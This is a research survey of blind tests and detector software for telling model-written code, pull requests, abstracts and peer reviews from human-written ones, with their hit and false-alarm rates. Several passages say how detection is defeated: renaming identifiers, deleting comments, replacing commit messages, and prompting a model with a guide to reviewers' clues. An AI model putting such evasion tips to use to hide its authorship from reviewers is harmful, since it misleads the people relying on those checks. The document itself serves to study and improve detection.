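As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published blind test in which professional reviewers try to tell whether a person or a model wrote complete pull requests. Several recent studies cover related questions. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) had participants review four snippets with randomly assigned statements about whether the author had used AI. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) put an AI label on code that people had written before ChatGPT existed. In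 both, the researchers told participants who had supposedly written the code, so neither tested whether participants could tell for themselves. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners on how they judge pull requests by people and by AI, and notes that these judgments are self-reported. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared real reviews of the two kinds of pull request but did not test whether reviewers could tell them apart.

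A complete pull request could be easier to judge than a single function, because it may contain hundreds of lines, a written description and tests, and the reviewer can question the contributor. But the surrounding code leaves both people and models less room for a recognisable style, and the contributor can pass the reviewer's questions to a model. Results for isolated functions do not show whether these difficulties outweigh the extra evidence.

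The tests also hide the author's identity, while maintainers often know a contributor's earlier work. Wang, Akins and colleagues suggest comparing a submission with the student's whole history to see whether it exceeds the student's apparent ability. The same comparison might reveal a sudden change in a contributor's style. But knowing a contributor can make a maintainer less suspicious, as it did with the kernel maintainer who accepted Levin's patch.

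The tests also don't show what people could learn with practice. Oedingen and colleagues describe their participants as untrained and leave open how well people would do after studying labelled examples. In the survey of 27 developers, about half saw one labelled pair before each type of task. Those who did averaged 59.5% over code and prose together, compared with 52.5% for the rest. With 14 people in one group and 13 in the other, this is only a hint that examples help, and one example is very little training. Twelve of the 16 API experts had moderate or extensive experience with AI tools, but using such tools is not the same as practice with feedback. A developer who guesses that a model wrote a colleague's code seldom finds out whether the guess was right.

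All the models tested are old by the standards of December 2026, and only Yeadon and colleagues compared two generations under the same conditions. Their markers' ratings, converted to a scale from 0 for "definitely AI" to 3 for "definitely human", averaged 0.03 for GPT-3.5 and 0.47 for GPT-4 when the models received nearly unaltered assignments. With clearer instructions, the averages rose to 0.20 and 1.17, compared with 2.37 for students. Clearer instructions raised GPT-4's average by more than switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did on the nearly unaltered assignments. Submissions that mixed equal numbers of student and GPT-4 plots averaged 1.30, so adding students' work to GPT-4's barely changed how human the submissions looked.

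## Blind tests with papers, abstracts and other expert prose

In most blind tests on prose, reviewers and lecturers did little or no better than guessing, even though prose gives a writer more choice than code does and so should give a reader more evidence of who wrote it. In a few tests, readers were right at least nine times out of ten.

### Reviewers judging abstracts

In *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked 17 people who had reviewed for leading human-computer interaction conferences to rate how much AI had contributed to six abstracts, from 0 (completely human) to 10 (completely AI). Each reviewer saw three versions of two abstracts published before ChatGPT's release: the original, a paraphrase by Google's Gemini, and a version that Gemini had developed from the paraphrase using the paper's introduction and conclusion. The originals averaged 4.4 and the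 developed versions 5.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paraphrases averaged 2.7, so reviewers rated the abstracts that Gemini had only reworded as the most human. These ratings cannot be converted into the share of abstracts that reviewers identified correctly, and all three versions contain material that people wrote.

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed abstracts of papers from 2019 to 2022 to 33 readers with machine-learning expertise. Each abstract was the original, the original edited by the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, or one that Llama had generated from the paper. The readers had to choose among these three answers and were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), where guessing would give 33%. They called 3 of the 33 generated abstracts and 3 of the 32 human ones fully generated (9% of each). They suspected at least some use of a model in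 56% of the human abstracts and 53% of the generated or edited ones.

Surgeons showed a little more skill in a test by Stadler, Sudah and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of ChatGPT-Generated Abstracts Within Shoulder and Elbow Surgery Poses a Challenge*. Eight reviewers with at least five years of experience judged 50 abstracts, half published and half written by ChatGPT. They caught 62% of ChatGPT's abstracts and wrongly flagged 38% of the published ones. If models wrote a fifth of the abstracts at a journal, only about 29% of flags from reviewers with these rates would be correct.

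Lecturers have done about as well with academic writing. Fiedler and Döpke tested 63 lecturers, who recognised 57% of AI-generated excerpts and 64% of human ones, according to *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review of such tests (Ramos, 2026). This implies a false-alarm rate of 36%. In *DEDICAITE*, 295 university teachers recognised 58% of ChatGPT's texts and 72% of students' texts, a false-alarm rate of about 28%. Both groups had some ability to tell AI and human writing apart, but too little to support an accusation against one author.

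All of those tests used models from 2024 or earlier. *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model wrote abstracts for the same 15 urology studies, working from the body of each paper without its title or authors' names. Eight urologists then read all 60 abstracts, 15 by people and 45 by models. Excluding a few "unsure" answers, they correctly identified 49% of the model-written abstracts and wrongly flagged 38% of the human ones as model-written.

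The urologists correctly identified 57% of GPT-5.5's abstracts as model-written, 51% of Gemini's and 40% of Claude's. They also wrongly flagged 38% of the human abstracts. Hack and colleagues compare the model figures with the 62% of human abstracts classified correctly, but the 38% is a more useful comparison. The urologists flagged GPT-5.5's abstracts noticeably more often than human ones, which suggests a modest ability to recognise them, but they flagged Claude's hardly more often. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right.

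### How typical these results are

Ramos collected 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise AI-generated text, images or voices. In 17 studies, the researchers were not confident that people could do better than chance. In six they were confident, and in the rest they took no clear position. Of 24 results on text, Ramos counts only two as clearly above chance, one for stories in Hungarian and one for chat conversations. Average accuracy across the studies of application statements, essays and manuscripts was 58%.

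The count of two is probably too low, because Ramos calculated the margin of error for each result from the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each one read. In one study, two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and they agreed closely with each other. Ramos's method treats them as a sample of two, which gives a margin of error from about a third to nearly 100%, so their result counts as compatible with guessing.

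The number of judges still matters, because two people can show that the task is possible but not how many other assessors could do it. Ten of the 30 studies had 20 or fewer judges, and all ten concerned text. Failure by a panel this small is also hard to interpret. If one reviewer in ten were very good at recognising model-written abstracts, a panel of eight would include no such reviewer about 43% of the time.

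### Introductions and complete papers

In one study, expert readers did no better than guessing on texts longer than an abstract, although the theory of detection predicts that more text should help. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, asked five healthcare simulation researchers to judge introductions of 500 to 600 words from articles in their field. The researchers chose among five degrees of AI use, from fully human to fully generated by GPT-4o, and were right 19% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.

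The task was partly unfair, because the lightest degree of AI use was only a check of spelling and punctuation. But the raters did no better on the clearest cases: they called 13 of 30 fully human introductions fully AI-generated, and only 3 of the 30 that were. They may have associated polished academic prose with AI, but there were only five raters, so the habits of one or two could also explain the pattern.

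Complete papers have been just as difficult to identify. In a test by Jain, included in Ramos, 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons judged manuscripts of about 2,500 words and were right 54% of the time. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes three papers that an AI system generated and its developers submitted to a workshop, but the reviewers' task was to assess the papers' quality, not to identify who wrote them.

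In a blind comparison, *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-generated reviews of 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal against 77 human reviews. It measured how well each kind agreed with the editors' final decisions, which doesn't show whether readers could tell the AI reviews from the human ones.

### People who often write with models

The strongest evidence that people can recognise model-written prose comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), which Ramos does not include. The study had five rounds of 60 articles each, all under about 1,000 words. Half of each round came from American news outlets and magazines. A model wrote the other half, given the human articles' titles and subtitles, a target length and the name of the publication. Readers labelled each article, rated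 their confidence and explained their decision, without receiving feedback on their answers.

Five people took part in the first round, which used GPT-4o. Four of them did not use language models for writing, and they did little better than guessing, with a hit rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of about 52%. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The fifth edited model-written text every day and made almost no mistakes.

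The researchers then looked for more people like the fifth reader. They recruited ten who often used models and had worked as editors or writers, and gave them five articles that most of the original readers had misjudged. Those who got at least four right went on to the full first round, where they needed a score of 90%. Four of the ten passed both tests and joined the fifth reader on a panel of five experts. The panel's results on the first round are weak evidence about frequent users in general, because a high score was required to join. The other four rounds are a better test because they used new articles.

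| Round | How the model wrote its articles | Majority vote: hit rate | Majority vote: false-alarm rate | Range of individual hit rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 87–97% |
| 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 80–100% |
| 3 | GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 0% | 87–100% |
| 4 | o1-Pro | 96.7% | 0% | 17–100% |
| 5 | o1-Pro, told how to avoid detection | 100% | 0% | 0–100% |

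The experts' majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, which was among the 240 in the new rounds. To make detection harder in the third round, the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase its articles sentence by sentence and use the names of real people from the human articles, because the experts had found invented names easy to spot. For the fifth round, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they relied on, compiled these into a guidebook and told o1-Pro to write articles that would fool someone following it. The experts became less confident, but their majority vote was no less accurate.

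Individual experts were less dependable. One caught only 17% of o1-Pro's articles and none of the disguised ones, after treating contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Another, who had never used Claude, flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude round. Across all rounds, the five experts on average caught 87% of the model-written articles and flagged about 6% of the human ones. If 1% of articles were model-written, only about 14% of the flags from a single expert with those average rates would be correct. The panel flagged none of the 150 human articles, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, about a third of its flags would be correct if 1% of articles were model-written.

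### What the experts noticed

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. The non-experts also looked at vocabulary, but tended to treat any fancy word as a sign of AI. The experts knew which words models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do, while the non-experts often believed the opposite.

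One expert noticed the names that models gave to invented people, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included an Emily or a Sarah. Others noticed that models use "notes" or "explains" where journalists repeat "says", or that all the quoted experts in a model's article spoke in the same style as the article itself. Vocabulary could also mislead the panel, because human authors sometimes write "delve" and "crucial".

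Readers in the less successful tests often had plausible rules too. One reader tested by Akpinar and colleagues took numbers in an abstract as a sign of a human author, and was right about that abstract. Others thought a model had written complicated phrases or non-native English that came from people. The pattern was clearer in the test by Stadler and colleagues, where reviewers caught ChatGPT's abstracts mostly through unrealistic data and wrongly flagged published ones mainly because of their writing style.

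### The structure of an argument

A model can change its vocabulary more easily than the way it builds an argument. Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026), in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, examined this in the introductions of 76 applied linguistics articles. They used the linguist John Swales's framework, which divides an introduction into three "moves". The author establishes a territory by explaining why the topic matters and what others have found, then identifies a niche, such as a gap in earlier research, and occupies it by presenting the new study. The three moves are made up of ten smaller steps.

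Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote their own introductions to the same papers, given each paper's content and details of the works cited in the original introduction. The researchers then labelled the steps with an automatic annotator that was nearly as accurate as trained people.

Human authors chose among the available steps, while the models tended to cover most of them. Human introductions used 5.3 of the ten steps on average, and 28% left out a whole move. The models averaged 6.1 to 7.4 steps and nearly always included all three moves. About a third of the human authors began with earlier research, which the models did in at most 12% of introductions. Some human authors opened with the purpose of their study, but none of the 608 generated introductions did.

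Sadallah and colleagues then tested whether a person could use these differences. A student researcher from outside the project received the framework and a summary of the patterns, then judged 60 original introductions and 60 that Claude Opus 4.8 had written for the same papers. The student was right on 108 of the 120. The student caught all 30 of the introductions Claude wrote with definitions of the moves added to its prompt, and 24 of the 30 (80%) it wrote with the basic prompt. The student must therefore have mistaken 6 of the 60 originals (10%) for generated ones.

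The result shows that a reader can recognize text from a recent model, but it comes from only one reader. The summary described patterns in the same collection of introductions, so the student had unusually good information about what to look for. No second reader worked without the summary, so it is impossible to say how much it helped. The student cited structure as a reason in 118 cases and writing style in 15, but this is a self-report, and the wording was visible throughout. Introductions also follow different patterns in other disciplines, and even in other branches of applied linguistics.

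An author might try to defeat this method by asking a model for a less orderly introduction. The definitions given to Claude mentioned that moves could appear in any order, but its introductions became more uniform. The researchers did not test a prompt designed to imitate human variety.

### Why the results differ

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) calls earlier studies "incomparable in almost every aspect". As the table shows, the judges, texts and models all differ from one test to the next.

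| Test | Judges | Texts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akpinar and colleagues | 33 readers with machine-learning expertise | Abstracts, counting only "fully generated" as a flag | 9% | 9% |
| Hack and colleagues | 8 urologists | Abstracts | 49% | 38% |
| Stadler and colleagues | 8 surgical reviewers | Abstracts | 62% | 38% |
| *DEDICAITE* | 295 university teachers | Texts by students and ChatGPT | 58% | 28% |
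| Russell and colleagues, non-experts | 4 readers | Magazine and news articles | 57% | 52% |
| Russell and colleagues, experts judged singly | 5 frequent users | Magazine and news articles | 87% | 6% |
| Sadallah and colleagues | 1 informed student | Introductions | 90% | 10% |

Experience with models explains part of the difference, but the kind of experience seems to matter. Three of Russell and colleagues' non-experts had jobs that involved writing or editing, and the fourth used models every day for other purposes, but neither background was enough. The readers recruited by Akpinar and colleagues had all used language models, and about 70% of the study's participants reported good or in-depth knowledge of them. Russell and colleagues' successful experts regularly wrote or edited text with a model. Even so, six of the ten recruits with that background failed the screening, a hard test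 of five articles that may have turned away some capable people. The study shows that some frequent users are excellent judges, but not how many.

Written advice is a weaker substitute. In *DEDICAITE*, some of the teachers received instructions on linguistic cues, but overall accuracy was about 65% with or without them. Teachers outside the humanities caught 75% of the model-written texts with instructions and 59% without. This result comes from one subgroup, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

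Text length alone explains little of the difference in reviewers' accuracy. In the first round of Russell and colleagues' study, experts and non-experts read the same articles and got very different results, and the surgeons who read complete manuscripts did worse than those who read abstracts. Extra text helps only readers who know what to look for. The type of text may matter more. Magazine articles contain quotations, named people and jokes, which gave the experts several of their clues. Scientific abstracts have few of these, and journals expect human authors to follow a formula. Russell and colleagues make no claims about scientific papers. The most useful test still to be done would give abstracts and full papers to readers like their experts.

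The instructions and material that a model receives also affect what a reader can find. Stadler and colleagues gave ChatGPT only a title, so it had to make up the results, and the reviewers noticed unrealistic numbers. Hack and colleagues removed that clue by giving their models the real results, as an author who wants help with a genuine paper normally would. But the introductions that Claude wrote with definitions of the moves show that a richer prompt doesn't always hide the model.

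The use of newer models does not explain the conflicting results either. The urologists struggled with models from 2026, while the linguistics student did well against another 2026 model. Both tests predate the strongest models of December 2026, so they do not show how readers would do with those.

Majority voting explains why the expert panel was more accurate than its individual members. If five readers are each right 91% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be wrong on about two articles in 300. The panel was wrong on one. Its members looked for different clues, which probably made their mistakes more independent. Voting would have helped the urologists much less, because they agreed on who had written an abstract no more often than chance would predict. Russell and colleagues paid $2 for each judgement, so using all five experts cost $10 per article.

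Readers may do much worse when they don't know that a model could be involved. In the study of chat conversations that Ramos includes, participants were right 85% of the time if they knew their partner might be a chatbot, and 52% otherwise. The study had only 21 participants. Awareness cannot explain why the experts outperformed the urologists, since both groups knew what they were looking for, but it matters for ordinary peer review, where reviewers are thinking about the research. Sharma (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as Author*, discusses a study in which 11 of 14 scientific reviewers did not realise that GPT-4o had written the manuscript they received. We cannot tell from this study how often the same reviewers would have suspected a model if a human had written the manuscript.

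## Software that detects model-written code

The developers surveyed by Xu, Ni and colleagues did no better than guessing at whether a person or a model had written a function. A detector the researchers trained on the same collection of functions classified 99.2% of new Python functions correctly, while Writer and ZeroGPT, two commercial detectors designed for prose, classified about 54% correctly. But the trained detector did much worse on Java functions from newer projects, where it flagged nearly a fifth of the human-written ones as model-written.

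### Scoring how predictable the code is

A language model mostly picks likely tokens when it writes, and a detector can use this in reverse:

1. It runs the finished code through a language model, which need not be the one that wrote it.
2. At each position, it records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appears.
3. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities.
4. It flags the code if the average is above a threshold, because very predictable code is more likely to come from a model.

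Ye, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code*, report that the AUROC of such detectors is around 32% lower on code than on prose. In their tests on two sets of Python problems, the method above averaged an AUROC of 0.62 on one and 0.55 on the other.

The main reason is that code has low entropy, which also makes it hard to watermark. For example, the first line of a Python function has to end with a colon, whoever writes it. Ye and colleagues found that over 70% of code tokens have an entropy below 1, so a 100-token function may contain only about 30 tokens that help to identify its author. The scores were also better when the model scoring the code had also written it, but a reviewer seldom knows which model to use.

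### Changing the code and comparing the versions

DetectGPT (2023) makes small changes to a text and checks whether the new versions are less probable than the original. The changes usually lower the probability of a model's text, because the model had already chosen likely words, but they may raise or lower the probability of a person's text. This method still relies on token probabilities, and its AUROC on the Python problems was only about 0.60.

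Ye and colleagues compare whole programs instead. Their detector removes the comments and asks a language model to explain the code and then rewrite it. Another model scores how similar the two versions are, and the detector averages the scores over several rewrites. A high average suggests that a model wrote the original. In one example, rewriting a model's function for calculating Catalan numbers changed little more than one loop, while rewriting a person's function for checking a data structure changed its name and reorganised its logic.

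With eight rewrites, the average AUROC was about 0.80 on one problem set and 0.82 on the other. Code that solved its problem correctly was harder to detect than code that failed, which is a problem for reviewers because contributors usually test their code before submitting it. Renaming was a bigger problem, because every detector tested fell to about chance when the researchers replaced half of the names in the model's code with meaningless ones. An editing tool can do this without changing what the program does.

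### Adding up small clues

A classifier that learns from labelled examples can use any feature that differs between human and model code. Oedingen and colleagues built a very simple one, called a naive Bayes classifier. They counted how often each token appeared in human and ChatGPT solutions to programming problems, and kept the roughly 1,366 tokens that appeared at least 32 times in each group. To judge a new program, the classifier calculates

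P(ChatGPT | tokens) = *g* / (*g* + *h*)

Here *g* is the prior probability that ChatGPT wrote the program, multiplied by the probability of each of the program's tokens in ChatGPT's code, and *h* is the same product for human code.

On average, a program contained 144 of the tokens on the list. Suppose each is 10% more common in one group than in the other, with 84 favouring ChatGPT and 60 favouring a human. If both authors were equally likely at the start, one token that favours ChatGPT raises the probability that ChatGPT wrote the program from 50% to only 52%. All 144 together leave a surplus of 24 tokens for ChatGPT, which makes the odds 1.1²⁴, or almost 10 to 1, and the probability 91%. A reader would have to remember the frequencies of more than a thousand tokens and combine 144 of them to do the same.

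The classifier was right on 87.8% of programs, whereas people did no better than guessing on the same kind of code. It caught 95% of the model-written programs, but the published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 19% of the human-written ones. Layout explains little of its success, since accuracy was still 86.1% after the researchers ran every program through the same formatting tool. The classifier is "naive" because it treats tokens as independent. A program that contains "try" usually contains "except" too, so the classifier counts one clue twice and can become overconfident.

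More complex classifiers reached 98.3% on the same data, and 94.0% after formatting. Oedingen and colleagues tested all of these classifiers on problems that were not in the training data. When they divided the solutions at random instead, most scores were about four percentage points higher, because solutions to the same problem appeared in both the training and test data.

### Training on matched pairs

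The functions in the survey by Xu, Ni and colleagues came from a much larger collection of 288,000 Python pairs and 222,000 Java pairs, each containing a human-written function and ChatGPT's version of it. Their detector uses a model that turns each function into a list of numbers. Training makes these lists more alike for functions of the same origin and less alike for functions of different origin. A final step converts a new function's list into a probability that ChatGPT wrote it.

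Training on the labelled pairs mattered more than this design. Detectors built for prose reached about 98% accuracy on Python after the researchers retrained them on the same pairs. The commercial detectors, which had no such training, classified nearly everything as human-written, with hit rates of 9% and 12% for model-written code.

A detector trained on these pairs may learn some patterns that don't hold elsewhere. ChatGPT's Python functions averaged 57 tokens and the human ones 104, partly because ChatGPT saw only a short description and sometimes left gaps for the user to fill in. It also took almost all its function names from the description. A model working inside a real project can see the surrounding code, so its functions may be longer and more complete.

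### Unfamiliar code

The false alarm rate of nearly one in five comes from 376 human-written functions in three repositories created after 2022. Some of the programmers may have used a model, so a few of these flags could be correct. But other researchers have found similar or larger losses with more careful controls, as the table shows. Most of the table's scores are F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

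| Detector | Score on familiar code | What changed | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Ni and colleagues, Java | 0.97 (accuracy) | Newer repositories and a different prompt | 0.82 (accuracy) |
| *Droid*, trained on general software | 0.99 | Competition problems | 0.54 |
| *Droid*, trained on competition problems | 0.98 | General software | 0.50 |
| *Droid*, trained on Python | 0.99 | C and C++ | 0.80 |
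| *AICD Bench*, average of detectors | 0.63 | General software and research code | 0.20 |
| Chauhan and Nur | 0.99 | New languages and new kinds of code | 0.85 |

*Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) collects over a million code samples from 43 models in seven programming languages. A detector trained on all of this data had an F1 of 0.99, but one trained on a single kind of code did badly on other kinds. Performance usually fell less when a detector was tested on a programming language it hadn't been trained on, especially if it had been trained on a similar one, as with C++ and Java.

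Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) extended the collection to two million samples and 77 models in *AICD Bench*. They trained detectors on competition problems and tested them on other kinds of code. The average F1 on that code was 0.20, well below the 0.46 that random answers would get over the whole test. The detectors had learned to rely on features of competition code, such as a class called "Solution", and often flagged human code that looked different. But the average probably makes detection look worse than it is. Six of the fifteen trained detectors had stopped distinguishing between items, as they all had an overall score of 0.18, which is what a detector gets by giving every item the rarer label.

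A competition with a very similar design, SemEval-2026 Task 13, produced better results. About 457,000 of its 500,000 training samples were in Python, according to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), and the test added five languages and two kinds of code. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) trained their detector to give the same answer with and without a program's original names, among other precautions. Its F1 fell from 0.993 to 0.845, so careful training can prevent much of the loss.

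Detectors seem to have less trouble with new models than with new kinds of code. Orel, Azizov and colleagues note that on CodeMirage, a 2025 benchmark covering ten models and ten languages, some trained detectors kept an F1 above 0.80 on paraphrased code and on code from models they hadn't been trained on.

Model-written code is harder to detect when it is deliberately disguised. Orel, Paul and colleagues told some models to write like a human and trained others to prefer human-like code. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 10% of this disguised code. A research detector for prose caught 73%, but it also flagged 60% of human code. The researchers' own two detectors each caught 92%, and the larger one wrongly flagged 2% of human code and the smaller one 7%. Both were trained on data that included disguised code, so they might miss more code that is disguised in a new way.

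### Current models and the importance of comments

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, tested detectors on files from eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Their detector uses two versions of a small code model, one trained further on model-written files and the other on human-written files. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the probability from the first version and subtracts the logarithm from the second:

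*s* = log P(token | earlier code, model-trained) − log P(token | earlier code, human-trained)

Averaging *s* over the file gives its score. The calculation resembles naive Bayes, except that each token's probability depends on the code before it. The score also avoids the main weakness of predictability scores. For example, both versions assign a high probability to the colon after a function's first line, so the two terms nearly cancel and the colon hardly affects the score.

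The researchers set each detector's threshold at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that setting, six methods based on predictability caught less than 1% of the files that a model had written or changed, which is no better than flagging files at random. The smaller *Droid* detector design, retrained on the same data, caught 36%, and the best version of the new detector caught 48%. That version did as well on files wholly rewritten by four models that were not in its training data as on those wholly rewritten by the four that were.

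Much of this success came from comments. The basic version's hit rate fell from 47% to 21% when the researchers left comments out of the score, and to 6% when they scored only the code tokens. AUROC fell much less when they excluded comments, from 0.84 to 0.80. A contributor who wanted to avoid detection could delete the comments in seconds.

### Files with more than one author

Most work on a codebase changes existing files, where a few model-written lines have little effect on the file's average score. A model filling a gap in a human-written file also copies the naming and layout of the code around it. In tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues, a standard classifier did barely better on such files than calling every file human. Scoring each file in blocks of eight or sixteen lines helped, but only when the model's passages were long enough to fill a block. When the model's lines made up less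 than a fifth of a file, scoring by block gave almost no advantage.

Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), in *HybridCodeAuthorship*, tested whether detectors could find individual lines written by a model. They took 4,196 Python files written before language models were widespread and had a model replace selected passages with descriptions of what the code should do. The model then wrote new code from those descriptions. A model wrote about 17% of the lines in the finished collection.

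One of the larger *Droid* detectors found 98% to 99% of these lines by flagging almost everything, and between 73% and 98% of its flags were wrong, depending on the model and the type of line. The other detector, AIGCode Detector, had the best published F1, 0.56 for single lines and 0.48 for longer passages. Its published F1 is often lower than both its precision and its recall, which can happen only if all three are averages of separate scores for human and model lines. If so, even its best hit rate was only about 14 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, and its F1 cannot be compared directly with that of the *Droid* detector.

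Xu, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.625 for their detector on the same lines, but its AUROC was 0.59, not much better than guessing. It was better at detecting whether a file contained any model-written code, with an AUROC of 0.79. Pointing a reviewer to specific lines is therefore harder than pointing them to a file, although it would be more useful.

### Which agent wrote a pull request

Detection software can use other parts of a pull request as well as its code. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) examined 33,580 pull requests by five coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Its classifier used 41 features of the commit messages, the pull request and the code, and identified which agent wrote each one with an F1 of 97.2%.

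For Codex, much of this signal was outside the code. Multiline commit messages accounted for 67.5% of the classifier's total feature importance. Claude Code was easier to recognise from its code, with the frequency of conditional statements accounting for 27.2%. These percentages describe what one classifier relied on, and it might have found other clues without the commit messages.

Tests that use only code suggest that detection depends heavily on the messages. In *AICD Bench*, the best detector had an F1 of 0.33 at classifying samples as human or as coming from one of eleven model families. It recognised 81% of the samples from OpenAI's models but only 18% of Gemini's and 7% of DeepSeek's. On a similar task with ten families, Chauhan and Nur found that standard training gave an accuracy of 88.4% but an F1 of 0.086. Human code made up 88.4% of the data, so a classifier that labelled every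 sample human would have had almost exactly these scores.

Choosing among five agents is easier than choosing among eleven model families and a human, and a pull request usually contains more code than one sample. A developer can also replace an agent's commit message with their own, so the fingerprints are useful for studying agents that work openly but are much weaker evidence about someone who hides their use of one. Choosing among agents also doesn't show whether the classifier could recognise a pull request written by a person.

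### How many false alarms a team could accept

A team that receives 200 human-written pull requests a week and will accept one false flag a week can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per pull request. If each pull request changes five files, one flagged file is enough to flag the whole request, and errors in different files are independent, the detector can wrongly flag only about 0.1% of files.

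The best evidence on real human code comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues, who ran their detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. It wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of files, depending on the version. At 0.55%, the team would see five or six wrongly flagged pull requests a week. Highlighting individual lines would be much worse, because the detector wrongly flagged 17% of human-written lines, or about 17 in a 100-line file.

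The detector's errors are probably not independent, because one person's files resemble each other. Fewer pull requests might be flagged than if the errors were independent, but the same few contributors would be flagged repeatedly. The error rate also varied by programming language, and for the worst language it was about ten times the average. Files from before 2022 don't show how the detector would treat people who have since learned some of their habits from models.

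Five or six false alarms a week would be tolerable if a flag only led to a second look, but not if it led the team to reject the work or accuse its author. None of these studies reports how many model-written files a detector would still catch if its false-alarm rate were held to the stricter limit of 0.1% per file.

Misses are the larger problem at the looser limit, where the hit rate is 48% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. If a model had contributed to half of all files, about 98% of flags would be right, but roughly a third of the unflagged files would still contain a model's work, even if nobody had removed the comments. If a model had contributed to 1% of files, about a third of flags would be right. A team could use such a detector to pick files for extra review, but could not assume that the rest were human-written.

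## Software that detects model-written papers and peer reviews

The best commercial detectors catch nearly all peer reviews written entirely by a model, and they seldom flag academic prose written before ChatGPT. They are less reliable when a person used a model to word their own judgement, which many conferences allow.

### Tests on individual reviews

In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 788,984 reviews of papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, half written by people and half by five models. They tested 18 existing detectors. Using only human reviews from before ChatGPT's release, they set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag about one human review in 1,000.

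Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two related language models, caught 17.1% of the reviews written by GPT-4o, 43.5% of Claude's and 61.5% of Gemini's. No other existing detector caught more than 2.3% of any of these models' reviews. With a looser limit of one false alarm in 100, Binoculars caught between 45.2% and 85.5%, depending on the model.

General-purpose detectors ignore the paper under review, which a conference always has. Yu and colleagues' own method, Anchor, makes use of it:

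1. A model writes a review of the same paper, which serves as the anchor.
2. An embedding model converts the anchor and the suspect review into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
3. The detector calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is higher when the reviews are closer in meaning.
4. It flags the suspect review if the similarity is above a threshold.

A conference can't know which model a reviewer might have used, so the researchers generated anchors with several models and flagged any review that was similar enough to at least one of them. With false alarms limited to 1 in 1,000 human-written reviews, Anchor caught 63.5% of GPT-4o's reviews, 59.7% of Gemini's and 59.6% of Claude's. It caught far more of GPT-4o's reviews than Binoculars did, but no more of Gemini's. If 1% of reviews were model-written, a detector that caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged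 0.1% of human-written reviews would be correct in about 86% of its flags.

Yu and colleagues also read 32 reviews of five papers to compare GPT-4o's with people's. The human reviewers usually referred to specific sections, tables or results, and often named earlier work the paper had missed. GPT-4o's reviews named no specific related work, and most made similar generic criticisms. The researchers then generated 6,000 more reviews with instructions to avoid these habits, but detectors' AUROC changed by at most 0.01.

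### Polished or generated?

A conference that lets reviewers polish their prose with a model needs to tell a polished review from a generated one. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can do this, using human reviews from 2017 or earlier and several kinds of AI-assisted review. The table shows how often two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, labeled each kind "AI" in the harder of two test sets. Their other labels are "Mixed" and "Human".

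| How the review came about | Pangram: "AI" | GPTZero: "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A model had the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| The model also had advice on good reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model polished a person's review | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A person wrote the review alone | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot enforce a rule that lets reviewers use models only to polish their reviews. NeurIPS received over 75,000 reviews in 2025, and they calculate that a 3% false-alarm rate could produce 2,250 wrongful accusations. That total assumes that reviewers polished every review with a model. If they polished a fifth of the reviews, there would still be about 450 wrongful accusations.

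Under a complete ban, by contrast, Pangram would miss most of the polished reviews, since it labelled 74.7% of them "Human". GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of them "Human", but it also labelled 1% of the unassisted reviews "AI".

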